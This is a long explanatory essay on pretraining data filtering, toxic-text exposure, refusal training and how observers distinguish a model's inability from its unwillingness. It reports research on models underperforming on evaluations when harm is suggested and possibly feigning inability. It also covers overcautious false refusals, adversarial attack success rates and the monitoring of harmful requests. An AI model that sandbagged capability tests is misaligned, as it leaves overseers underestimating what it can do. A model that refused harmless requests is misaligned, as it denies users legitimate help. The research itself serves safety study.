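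So far the results are modest. In one programming problem, talkie had to write a function to decode words that another function had encoded by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus. The change is very small, but it suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Levine and colleagues report that such models improve slowly but steadily at programming as they get larger.

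Historical events are probably much harder to infer than principles. The model talkie predicted descriptions of events after 1930 less well than descriptions of earlier ones, especially when the events were from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the evidence for general relativity was available in 1911, but a model could not work out who would win an election in 1960 from text written before 1931.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

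A model doesn't need to infer missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The closed-book version contained only the question, while the open-book version added the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

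The result shows that a filtered model can still use information it is given. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could carry out a difficult project, because the questions were designed to need little more than finding the answer in a short passage. A user who already has the right abstract has also done much of the work. EleutherAI argues that a model with a search tool would add little, because the user could search directly. That seems right for looking up one fact, but it is less convincing for an agent that can find and compare hundreds of papers, because doing this by hand takes time and some expertise.

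Filtered models that had also been through circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. Ignorance can therefore protect against a model recalling hazardous material, while suppression can protect against it using that material. But none of the models resisted once they had been both retrained on the subject and given the abstract.

A filtered model's ability to use information it is given can be an advantage for a company that controls access to the model. EleutherAI suggests connecting the model to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. A virologist could then get help that the public could not, and the company would not have to train a second model.

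### Does filtering weaken as models improve?

In the 2021 blog post *Filtering vs finetuning*, Wu predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved. Suppose a developer removes racist documents from the corpus and a user asks for an essay in favour of an openly racist thesis. The model has still been trained on many essays, and may have been trained on statements similar to the thesis. A model that generalises well can combine these and infer what the user wants, even if it has never encountered such an intention before. Wu also expected fine-tuning to become more effective, because better models would need fewer examples to learn the values a developer wanted to teach.

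Evidence from 2026 suggests instead that filtering works better on larger models, at least for removing knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that token filtering slowed the learning of medicine more in the larger ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap in virology knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. The larger filtered models also regained less of that knowledge when fine-tuned on virology.

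These findings do not quite contradict Wu, because they compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and a filtered model can fall further behind while still improving. Suppose two models start with a loss of 4.00 on medical text (lower is better), and each tenfold increase in computation lowers the unfiltered model's loss by 10% and the filtered model's by 3%. After the first increase, the losses are 3.60 and 3.88, and the filtered model has learned as much medicine as an unfiltered one would with about a fifth of the computation, a 5-fold slowdown. After two more increases, the losses are 2.92 and 3.65, and the slowdown has grown to about 136-fold even though the filtered model predicts medical text better than it did before.

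The numbers are invented, but Rathi and Radford's filtered models did follow this pattern. Even if the gap keeps growing, a filtered model could still eventually know enough to help someone do harm, which is what matters for safety. Wu's example also concerned an attitude that a model could piece together from ordinary writing, whereas these experiments measured how well models predicted specialised text.

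Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, also when a search tool finds the examples. Even then, they think filtering would help, because a model without the knowledge would have to work through the subject in its written reasoning. Monitoring software would then have much more text in which to spot a harmful request.

### The dispute over search and tools

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided against filtering training data as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. Wei saw the appeal of a model without dangerous knowledge, but removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do. Removing more had mixed results, and Wei thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model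 would be far less useful to scientists.

Wei expected the problem to grow as models did more research with tools instead of relying on what they had learned. Anthropic had tried to filter that material as well, but this did not give it enough assurance. It preferred classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, which it can update when someone finds a way around them. Wei left open whether filtering might suit other subjects, especially those with few legitimate uses.

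Others took the argument about tools further. Even if a perfect filter kept all dangerous knowledge out of the model and harmed nothing else, the model could still find that knowledge on the web. To prevent that, a developer would have to train the model not to look for it or monitor what the model does. They argued that either safeguard, if it worked, would also stop a model that already had the knowledge, so the filter is redundant. Another objection is that people invented every existing weapon without being able to read about it first, so a sufficiently capable model could reinvent one even without the web.

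Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity that Wei had given too little evidence to settle the question. Wei had not said how sophisticated Anthropic's filters were, how much related knowledge the models lost, or whether the tests resembled textbook questions or real tasks. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. An experiment that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had published a few months earlier had looked more encouraging.

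O'Brien also thought developers could avoid much of the harm to science. In EleutherAI's experiments, replacing the removed documents with extra text on general biology made up for most of the loss of harmless knowledge. Like Rathi and Radford, O'Brien suggested offering a more complete version only to vetted users, such as registered biologists. O'Brien still sees a need for filtering in open-weight models, whatever companies with closed models decide.

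The redundancy argument is strongest if access controls never fail. If they sometimes fail, ignorance still adds protection. When a monitor misses, say, one harmful request in a hundred, a model that knows the answer can give it at once, but an ignorant one has to find and read sources first, which gives the monitor more chances to notice. A reply to the same objection, posted with Roland and colleagues' summary of their work, adds that feeding a model millions of tokens of virology is expensive, and that the developer of a closed model can watch for it.

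That defence doesn't help with an open-weight model, because its users can connect it to a search engine without anyone monitoring them. Filtering therefore protects such a model mainly against requests for knowledge that is hard to find with a search or hard to understand without help.

### Which kinds of ignorance last?

Broad concepts are the hardest to keep from a model because they appear in many kinds of text and can be supplied by one definition in a prompt. Hateful writing is probably also hard to prevent by filtering training data. EleutherAI suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require it. A model trained on text about anger, insults and a particular group may need little else to write a tirade against that group.

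Precise facts are easier to keep from a model, provided nothing else implies them. For example, if the document that gives a particular safe's combination is missing from the training data, even a more intelligent model can't work out the combination from reading about locks. A value that follows from a known formula is much less secure, since a capable model might calculate it. A model can still learn the safe's combination if it finds it in a search or reads it in a prompt.

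Practical skill depends on how much of the surrounding field the developer removes. With nearly all of medicine gone, Rathi and Radford's models answered health questions with fluent nonsense. A page of text would not have taught them medicine, just as a few examples of Python did not teach talkie to program. But a narrow filter leaves the model with most of the abilities that a dangerous skill shares with ordinary science. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some skills may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Wei's account is consistent with this, since the narrow filters had little effect. Keeping a model ignorant of a skill may therefore require leaving out much of the science around it, and Wei doubted that this would be worthwhile.

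## Must a model understand harm to refuse it?

A developer who keeps a subject out of the training data may still want the model to respond sensibly to questions about it. A model that has never read anything racist might not recognize a racist request, and might try to help. For this reason, Wu's 2021 blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* advises teaching a child about racism instead of sheltering her from it.

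As Wu acknowledges, the comparison between models and children is imperfect. Adults usually teach a child about racism by explaining it to her, not by leaving her alone with racist pamphlets. For models, Wu proposed keeping the racist documents in pretraining and then fine-tuning the model to argue against a racist thesis. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a model has to read hateful text or only text that explains it.

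Wu admits that filtering is easier than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs good examples, probably written by people, and developers have to make difficult decisions about what the model should say. Filtering lets developers avoid those decisions, but removing racist essays from the corpus doesn't settle what the model should do when a user asks for one.

Unlike the studies of schoolchildren, experiments on models can test sheltering directly, by pretraining several models on different text.

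### Less toxic text, weaker detection

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to find out how the choice of text affects a model. To study toxicity, they scored web documents with Perspective API, an automated classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be profane, insulting or threatening. They then removed every document above a cutoff score and trained a new model on the rest, repeating this with different cutoffs. The mildest filter removed about 2% of the text and the strictest 39%. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive and hateful language and tested whether it could identify new ones.

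Heavily filtering toxic documents out of the pretraining data made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not fully make up for the missing data. On every test, the models best at identifying toxic text were those pretrained on data from which only the *least* toxic documents had been removed.

Some of the loss may have come from having less text to learn from. The strictest filter also lowered the average score by 2.7% on question-answering tests that had nothing to do with toxicity. But a filter that removed badly written documents also shrank the corpus, and it improved toxicity detection by about 2%, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

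The effect on detection was probably modest. When Longpre and colleagues removed books, an unusually profane source, from a second corpus, detection fell by 1.3% and toxic writing by 6.2%. They didn't test refusals, and a model that is slightly worse at labelling hateful posts might still decline to write one.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to make polite afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, in steps of five percentage points up to 25% of the corpus. The 4chan posts therefore did not replace any of the clean text.

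Without further treatment, more 4chan text generally made the models more toxic. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including an instruction to be respectful and steering, which pushed the model's activations away from a toxicity direction as it wrote. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for text the models wrote in response to prompts about minority groups.

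| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic than the model trained without it, but ended up less toxic under every treatment. The advantage ranged from under two points with ordinary fine-tuning to 20 with weak steering. With steering, the best proportion of 4chan data was 10%, and models trained on more than that were harder to improve.

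Li and colleagues attribute the result to how a network stores concepts. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features' directions overlap. They define a feature's *entanglement* as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. If toxicity had a similarity of 0.9 to informal speech, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity would also push them 0.9 units away from informal speech, making the model more formal as well as less toxic.

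Researchers trained a tiny network to represent 12 features in four dimensions to see how entanglement depends on training data. A feature that was rare in the data was more entangled than the others, and it became less entangled as they added examples of it. Similarly, a model trained on very little abuse may not represent abuse separately from similar content. In Olmo-1B, probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average when the training data included 4chan. That gain is small, but accuracy rose more in a few parts of the network, and steering acts on the parts where the probes are most accurate.

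Steering also makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but it lowered toxicity by 33 points in the model trained on 4chan data and by only 5 in the clean model. Strong steering gave the 4chan model its score of 2.6 but raised its loss by 0.61, about twice as much as in the clean model.

The study's closest test of refusal used 200 adversarial requests for harmful content. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained on 4chan data, so exposure alone gave no protection. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% and 38.5% of the time, respectively. A better grasp of toxicity seems to have helped only when combined with steering. This calls for caution with open-weight models, since anyone who turned the steering off would have the more toxic model.

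### Explaining harm instead of showing it

A parent who explains racism to a child provides context that a 4chan post lacks. *Safety Pretraining* tested a comparable difference in training text, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then built up the training text in stages. At each stage, they gave the model safety training, fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems and measured its attack success rate. They measured after fine-tuning because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Before fine-tuning, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests, which would have hidden any difference between them.

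| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages plus reframed unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

For the reframed text, a language model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 to explain what was wrong or dangerous about their contents. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The refusals were the RefuseWeb dialogues, which came from the worst pages. For the moral education, the researchers rewrote those dialogues as articles about why the conduct is wrong.

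The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is the most direct evidence for Wu's view, because the safe-only model differed from the raw-text model mainly in the pages left out of its training data. *Safety Pretraining* concludes that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That may be right, but the gap is only five points. The discarded pages also contained history and other useful material, so the model's difficulty could partly come from knowing less in general.

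The reframed text brought the rate below that of the raw text, so a model can apparently learn what it needs from explanations, without the original pages. The remaining stages are weaker evidence about understanding, since a model that trains on refusals is practising the behaviour the test measures. The paper describes moral education as the largest gain, but in its own figures moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points and refusal training lowered it by 8.5. The researchers also added the stages in only one order, so moral education might have had a larger or smaller effect on its own.

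Several of the same researchers later studied when to introduce the reframed text and refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes similar models trained on 600 billion tokens, which received this material from the start, after 20% of the training, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model read only safe text. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The base models that received the material after 20% or 60% were the safest, and after fine-tuning on mathematics the best starting point was about 20%.

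Models that began later saw fewer refusals and less reframed text, so safety did not simply increase with the number of lessons. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model given these lessons before it has learned much language may pick up shallow rules of thumb. Plato's judges would also start late, learning about injustice only after an innocent youth. But the model that read only safe text missed both the explanations and the refusals, so its poor result doesn't show which it needed.

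The study also found that the models that best recognised harm were not the safest in ordinary use. Probes separated harmful from harmless text best in the models that had the lessons from the beginning, especially when the training text also contained tags marking harmful passages. But these models were safer than the others only with a method of generating text that repeatedly discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a harm tag. As with steering in Li and colleagues' experiment, better recognition helped most when the system used it directly.

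### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford found that filtering medicine out of a model's training data could make it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. If models needed to know about a subject to refuse questions about it, filtering should have made this harder. They fine-tuned chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and answer other requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the training three times with different random seeds.

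The model trained with blanks in place of medical words refused new health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse other requests notably more often. The model trained without medical documents did much worse. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had learned to refuse without learning which requests to refuse. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the refusal sentence with a single refusal token.

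Rathi and Radford think that the model trained with medical words blanked out learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. An unfiltered model knows both medicine and cookery, so it has to learn to tell them apart. For a model that has never read a medical word, nearly everything it should refuse is unfamiliar, so it can easily learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. A third model supports this account. It had read medical words in pretraining without having to predict them, so they were less unfamiliar to it, and it refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The account may also help explain the problems with document filtering, which leaves medical words scattered through the remaining text, though it is less clear why the document-filtered model refused so many ordinary requests.

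This trick wouldn't work for most hateful language. "Go back where you came from" contains only common words, all of which a model trained on carefully filtered text would have seen in stories about travel. To recognise the sentence as abuse, the model has to have learned how people use it. Rathi and Radford therefore see no contradiction between their result and the studies of toxicity.

The researchers' own filtered models had trouble with distinctions within medicine, the subject removed from their training data. Probes could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the filtered models did poorly when the researchers tried to separate text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Both are unfamiliar to a model that knows no medicine, so it could learn to refuse all medical questions,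 but probably not to discuss migraines while declining to discuss infections.

Rathi and Radford consider this good enough, because the model only has to refuse questions it can't answer anyway. That would suit a developer willing to block a whole subject, but it is less satisfactory for biology, where questions about making a vaccine and making a weapon may use many of the same terms. Medicine also isn't harmful in itself, so the experiment tested whether a model could recognise a subject, not whether it could tell dangerous requests from safe ones within that subject.

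It is also odd to call these replies refusals. A model with no medical knowledge that declines a medical question is much like von Wright's man on the riverbank. It has no answer to withhold, only an attempt that would probably have been fluent nonsense. Declining can still be useful, since a user is better off with a refusal than with invented medical advice.

### Does exposure matter only for propensities?

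EleutherAI speculates that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against propensities, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, because a model may have to understand bad behaviour in order to resist it. This would reconcile EleutherAI's own success with the disappointing results in *Safety Pretraining* and in Li and colleagues' study.

It tested the part about propensities on two chat models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The test measured how often each model complied with 250 harmful requests after various attempts to undo its safety training. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further fine-tuning, whereas filtering had made the models in EleutherAI's biology experiments much harder to retrain. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to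 one kind of adversarial prompt.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from two separate experiments with different models, filters and measures. The chat models were much smaller, and EleutherAI warns against assuming that its findings for them extend to leading models. The automated grader considered how correct and specific an answer was, as well as whether the model tried to comply. A model could therefore get a safer score because it was ignorant, so the score mixes ignorance with refusal, which the hypothesis separates.

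Other results suggest that the hypothesis draws its line in slightly the wrong place, because filtering does change some propensities. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models wrote less toxic text, and so did Li and colleagues' clean model until the exposed models were treated. In Li and colleagues' experiment, exposure had the narrower benefit of making later treatment more effective. Refusing is also a propensity, and Rathi and Radford's model acquired it more readily when trained without medical text.

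*Alignment Pretraining*, another 2026 study, examined how training text affects a model's tendency to act against human interests. The researchers added synthetic examples of well-behaved AI to the text and tested whether filtering out existing discussion of AI also helped. Filtering brought small further improvements in most settings, but none when the examples were added late in pretraining. If models had to read about badly behaved AI to avoid behaving like it, filtering should have made them worse. However, the filtered models were probably not ignorant of the behaviour itself, because they could still have learned about deceit and betrayal from stories about people.

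The results fit together better if exposure to harmful content matters most where harm depends on how people use familiar words. An insult made of ordinary words is the clearest case. Where unusual vocabulary identifies a subject, a model can learn to refuse the subject while knowing almost nothing about it. Exposure would therefore matter more for most requests to deceive or threaten someone than for questions about a rare pathogen. A proper test would train one model on a corpus with abusive text removed and another on the same corpus with technical text removed, then try to teach each model to refuse both kinds of request.

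Even where exposure to harmful text matters, it isn't enough to teach a model to judge that text correctly. The systems that misjudged reclaimed slurs in Chance and Chang's study were presumably trained on many slurs, but didn't learn to tell an insult from an expression of pride.

### Refusals that follow from beliefs

Someone who understands why an act is wrong can recognise new examples of it without a list. To find out whether a model can do something similar, researchers need to teach it a moral view without showing it any refusals based on that view. Ordinary requests for harmful content are a poor test, because the model may have read other chatbots' refusals in pretraining. Base models may also already have much of what they need to refuse. *SafeEvo* isolated a small part of each base model it studied, with under 1% of the parameters, and found that this part alone refused every harmful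 request in a test set that wasn't used to find it.

In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, the blogger 1a3orn (2025) avoided the problem by using moral views that chatbots don't normally enforce. 1a3orn fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter base model from Mistral on 6,000 questions and answers. Ordinary factual questions made up 45% of them. In another 45%, the assistant answered as a believing Catholic, on questions such as whether baptism has any effect on a person's life, and never declined to help. In the remaining 10%, the assistant refused for non-moral reasons, such as the input being gibberish or the answer requiring live information.

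The finished model refused about 80% of roughly 40 requests that conflicted with Catholic teaching, including one for arguments in favour of abortion. It refused only 8% of 40 requests that 1a3orn thought had nothing to do with Catholicism. At least one of those refusals was reasonable, because the user had asked why arguments against communism are false, and the Church has condemned communism. In another case, the model refused to help a user persuade a friend to give up online games, saying this would be manipulative, and recommended prayer as a healthier hobby.

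When 1a3orn left the non-moral refusals out of the training data, the refusal rate fell from 80% to 17%, with another 17% of replies deflecting the question. The model still expressed Catholic views. When asked for three reasons why abortion is good, it replied that abortion is not good and then listed the reasons supporters give. It could express a moral objection to a request but usually did not refuse. Training on refusals to read gibberish evidently taught it a form of reply that it could also use to refuse on moral grounds. This fits the evidence from inside models that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate.

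The experiment was small. Another language model judged the replies, and 1a3orn doubts that such judges are very reliable, though the ratings agreed with the blogger's own reading of the examples. A few misjudged replies are unlikely to explain the difference between 80% and 17%, which is about 25 of the 40 requests. Testing a model that had learned the non-moral refusals but no Catholic answers would help measure how much the beliefs added. 1a3orn also doesn't claim that commercial chatbots refuse on principle. Their developers want refusals for a mixture of ethical, commercial and safety reasons, and in many cases the refusals are probably rote.

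Training on reasons may also make refusals more accurate. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied false refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless question because its wording resembles that of a dangerous one. For instance, a model that has learned to refuse questions about shooting people might also refuse to say where to shoot a good photograph. Kim and Kim found that statements of refusal in the training examples made models more likely to rely on such superficial cues. Models trained only on the reasons made fewer of these mistakes and were about as safe.

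This doesn't necessarily conflict with 1a3orn's finding that a model needs practice in refusing. Kim and Kim studied safety training, where the reason is given as the reply to a harmful request, so the model is still trained on examples of an assistant explaining the problem instead of helping. 1a3orn's Catholic examples contained no refusals of objectionable requests. Training on reasons also doesn't guarantee good judgement. SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, was trained on both explained refusals and moral education, but according to *Beyond Safe Data* it refused to design an advertisement for diapers because it wouldn't help with children's products.

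The Mistral model might have been imitating the many Catholics on the web who explain what they won't do. 1a3orn therefore invented a religion, Gramenism, which worships a divine grass and condemns growing or eating only one crop. After training on about 12,000 examples, in the same proportions as before, the model refused roughly 60% of the requests that violated Gramenist teaching. For example, it declined to help a user plant a lawn with only one kind of grass, although no Gramenist in its training data had refused anything.

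Some of the failures came from misunderstanding the religion. When asked for a recipe for single-grain bread, which Gramenism forbids, the model gave one and praised the bread for honouring the divine unity of a single grain. It had learned to refuse on religious grounds but had this rule backwards. Refusing on principle requires an understanding of what the principle forbids, whereas a model can refuse everything unfamiliar without understanding what is wrong with a request.

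## How can an observer tell "cannot" from "will not"?

A model may say "I can't help with that" because it lacks the knowledge or the means to answer (a text-only model can't draw a cat). It may also use the same words when it refuses on principle, follows a rule that forbids the answer, or refuses whatever looks unfamiliar. An observer can ask a person which reason applies and usually believe the answer. Asking a model is less useful, because the same system produces the explanation and may be wrong about what it knows.

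### Sorting replies by their reasons

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) studied how much a reply reveals about the reason behind it. They collected 8,650 replies from public sets of chatbot conversations and training examples and sorted them into 16 categories, most of which fall into two groups. The table lists the main reasons in each group.

| The model should not | The model cannot |
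|---|---|
| A developer's instruction forbids it | It lacks the means, such as playing audio |
| It would be illegal | The task is beyond its skill |
| The information could cause harm | The event came after its training data ends |
| It would infringe intellectual property | Nobody knows the answer |
| It would expose someone's private details | The answer exists but was missing from its training data |
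| The content is sexual, violent or offensive | The user left out something it needs |
| | The question makes no sense |
| | The question asks for a personal preference it lacks |

Von Recum and colleagues call both groups refusals, but the replies on the right are admissions of inability.

A reply's wording often doesn't show whether the model cannot or will not comply. In the taxonomy's examples, "Sorry, I can't help with that" is the reply to requests for song lyrics, a dangerous virus, and the full text of a book that a library's chatbot has instructions not to print. Both reasons can also apply at once. If a user asks a text-only model for a gory picture, a rule forbids the picture, but the model couldn't draw it even without the rule.

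Four people independently labelled 501 of the replies. At least three of them chose the same category for about 70% of the replies, but all four agreed on only 27.5%, and no two agreed on 9%. The best automatic classifier matched the most common human choice 52.5% of the time and GPT-4o matched it 51.1%, while guessing would match it less than 8%.

The researchers had picked these replies for variety, which made them harder to label than typical ones. Many disagreements were also between neighbouring categories, such as illegal and hazardous, so agreement on "cannot" versus "should not" was probably higher than the reported figures. But some disagreements arose because the model had refused in one short sentence without giving a reason. The labellers then had to infer the reason from the request, so they were judging what a model would probably object to rather than what had stopped this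 one. They also couldn't easily check a claim such as "I don't have that information", because most developers don't publish their training data.

### Do models admit ignorance about the right questions?

An observer can test a model's claim not to know something by pressing it for an answer. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 models and five sets of questions in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* They wanted to find out whether models *abstain*, or decline to answer for lack of knowledge, on the questions they would get wrong.

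The *Refusal Index* measures whether a model is more likely to abstain on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. It ranks questions by the probability that the model abstains when allowed to, ranks them again by the probability that it would be wrong if it had to answer, and takes the correlation between the two rankings. The index is 1 if the rankings match exactly and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

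| Question | Chance of abstaining | Rank | Chance of being wrong | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| B | 20% | 2 | 60% | 3 |
| C | 50% | 3 | 40% | 2 |
| D | 90% | 4 | 95% | 4 |

The formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1), where *d* is the difference between a question's two ranks and *n* is the number of questions. The ranks differ by one for B and for C, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the index is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The index depends only on the order of the questions, so a model whose chances of abstaining were 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% would also score 0.8, although it would almost always answer D and almost always be wrong.

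Measuring these probabilities directly would mean asking every question many times. Pan and colleagues instead ask each question once, allowing the model to abstain, and then repeat the questions it abstained on with an instruction always to answer. Suppose a model abstains on 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of them wrong when it has to answer, an error rate of 90%. It gets 30 of the other 60 wrong, an error rate of 50%, so it tended to abstain on the questions it was more likely to get wrong. The method assumes that the tendencies to abstain and to answer wrongly follow a joint bell curve, and for these counts it gives an index of about 0.65. The model also correctly answered four questions it had first abstained on, so unless those were lucky guesses, it already knew the answers.

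On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, two Claude models had the highest index, 0.52. GPT-4.1 scored 0.28, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored lowest, at 0.12. Abstention rates ranged from 6% of questions for GPT-4.1 to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 93% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Instructions to be more cautious made models abstain more often but hardly changed the index, which means the models got little better at choosing when to abstain. A model's family predicted its index better than its size or accuracy did.

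Models did worse when the passages supplied with a question gave no clear answer. For five of them, the average index was 0.48 on facts from Wikipedia, 0.32 when the passage lacked the answer, and 0.24 when the passages contradicted one another. In the models tested, "I don't know" was therefore only moderate evidence of ignorance. All these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Pan and colleagues also warn that the index may not apply to safety refusals.

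### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

A model may have no answer because nobody has one, or because it never learned a fact that people know. In a 2026 experiment, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters received 2,338 ordinary quiz questions and 1,031 questions with no definite answer, such as predictions and matters of taste. A probe on the model's activations distinguished the two kinds with 97.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Yet the model abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so whether it abstained did not help an observer tell which questions had answers.

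The gap is large, but a small language model labeled which replies counted as abstaining, and a person checked only 15 of its labels. The probe may also have detected something that usually accompanies unanswerable questions, such as speculative wording. In that case, the probed model might not have represented the questions as unanswerable.

A model that recognises unanswerable questions may still get answerable ones wrong without any internal sign of the error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* that a model's internal states reflect patterns of recalling knowledge, not whether an answer is true. If they are right, a probe that appears to detect knowledge of an answer may detect only that the model is recalling something, which could be false.

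### A default that familiar names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, admits ignorance. They broke its activations down into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and followed how the features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced a reply.

When researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it didn't recognise, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features, while a familiar one activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. To test this, the researchers strengthened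 the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a sport, apparently at random.

Fine-tuning probably created this default. When the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport, outside any conversation with an assistant, the model completed it with "Pickleball". That is a reasonable continuation, since some sport has to come next, but it would be a poor answer to someone who wanted to know.

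The default can fail when the model recognises a name but can't answer the question about it. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to name a paper. The familiar name had evidently been enough to override the default.

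An admission of ignorance and a refusal can both begin with "I apologize", but the model admits ignorance unless something suggests that it knows the answer, and refuses only when something suggests harm. For example, it would write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refused to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Features for particular dangers activated more general features for harmful requests, which led to the refusal. The model seems to have learned the particular features mostly in pretraining and the general ones in fine-tuning.

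An observer who could see these features might therefore be able to tell the two replies apart. This would be difficult in practice, since the researchers traced only a few prompts in one model and found only part of the mechanism. For instance, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not stop the model from answering the question about Jordan. Son and colleagues also found heavy overlap between the two kinds of reply in other models, which adds to the difficulty.

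### Wrong answers from a model that knows

A model can give a wrong answer even when it knows the right one, though examiners usually take a wrong answer as a sign of ignorance. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got every one right. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. An examiner who saw only the second score would conclude that the model knew nothing about the subject.

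However, a feature in the model's activations that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. Goel and colleagues argue that signals of harm and refusal interfered with the step that normally selects the marked option. The model then often gave the wrong letter, so refusal affected the reply without being stated in it. The base model still scored 100% when the harmful statements were present, which suggests that the effect came from later training.

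Goel and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and they studied the behaviour partly to learn whether the model withholds answers strategically. The score alone is slight evidence against the model deliberately choosing wrong options, since that would have produced a score near 0% unless the model was also imitating a guesser. Whatever the cause, the same thing could happen in a test of dangerous knowledge if the questions sound harmful, and developers would then underestimate what the model could do. A model may also feign inability, which would undermine any test that relies on its answers.

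### Comparing the evidence

The table compares four kinds of evidence about a model that failed to answer, including the probes and relearning tests described earlier.

| Evidence | What it can establish | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The words of a reply | The model didn't help on this occasion | It said it can't, so it doesn't know |
| Asking again, or asking in a legitimate context | A reliably correct answer shows that it had the knowledge | It failed again, so it never knew |
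| A probe on its activations | The activations contain some information about the subject | The probe found nothing, so the knowledge is gone |
| Relearning cost | Much faster learning than in a similar model that never learned the subject indicates surviving knowledge | It learned the subject from new examples, so it must have known it before |

An ordinary user can only read replies and ask again. Anyone with a model's parameters can also use probes and retrain the model. But a relearning test requires a similar model for comparison, and often only the developer can train one.

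The first two kinds of evidence tend to make a model look more ignorant than it is, because refusal, suppression or a poorly chosen question can hide knowledge. Retraining tends to make the model look as if it knew more than it did, because it also teaches the model new things. Agreement between kinds of evidence with opposite biases is therefore stronger evidence than several results of one kind. For example, asking the same question in 20 ways may add little, since a single safeguard could block all 20.

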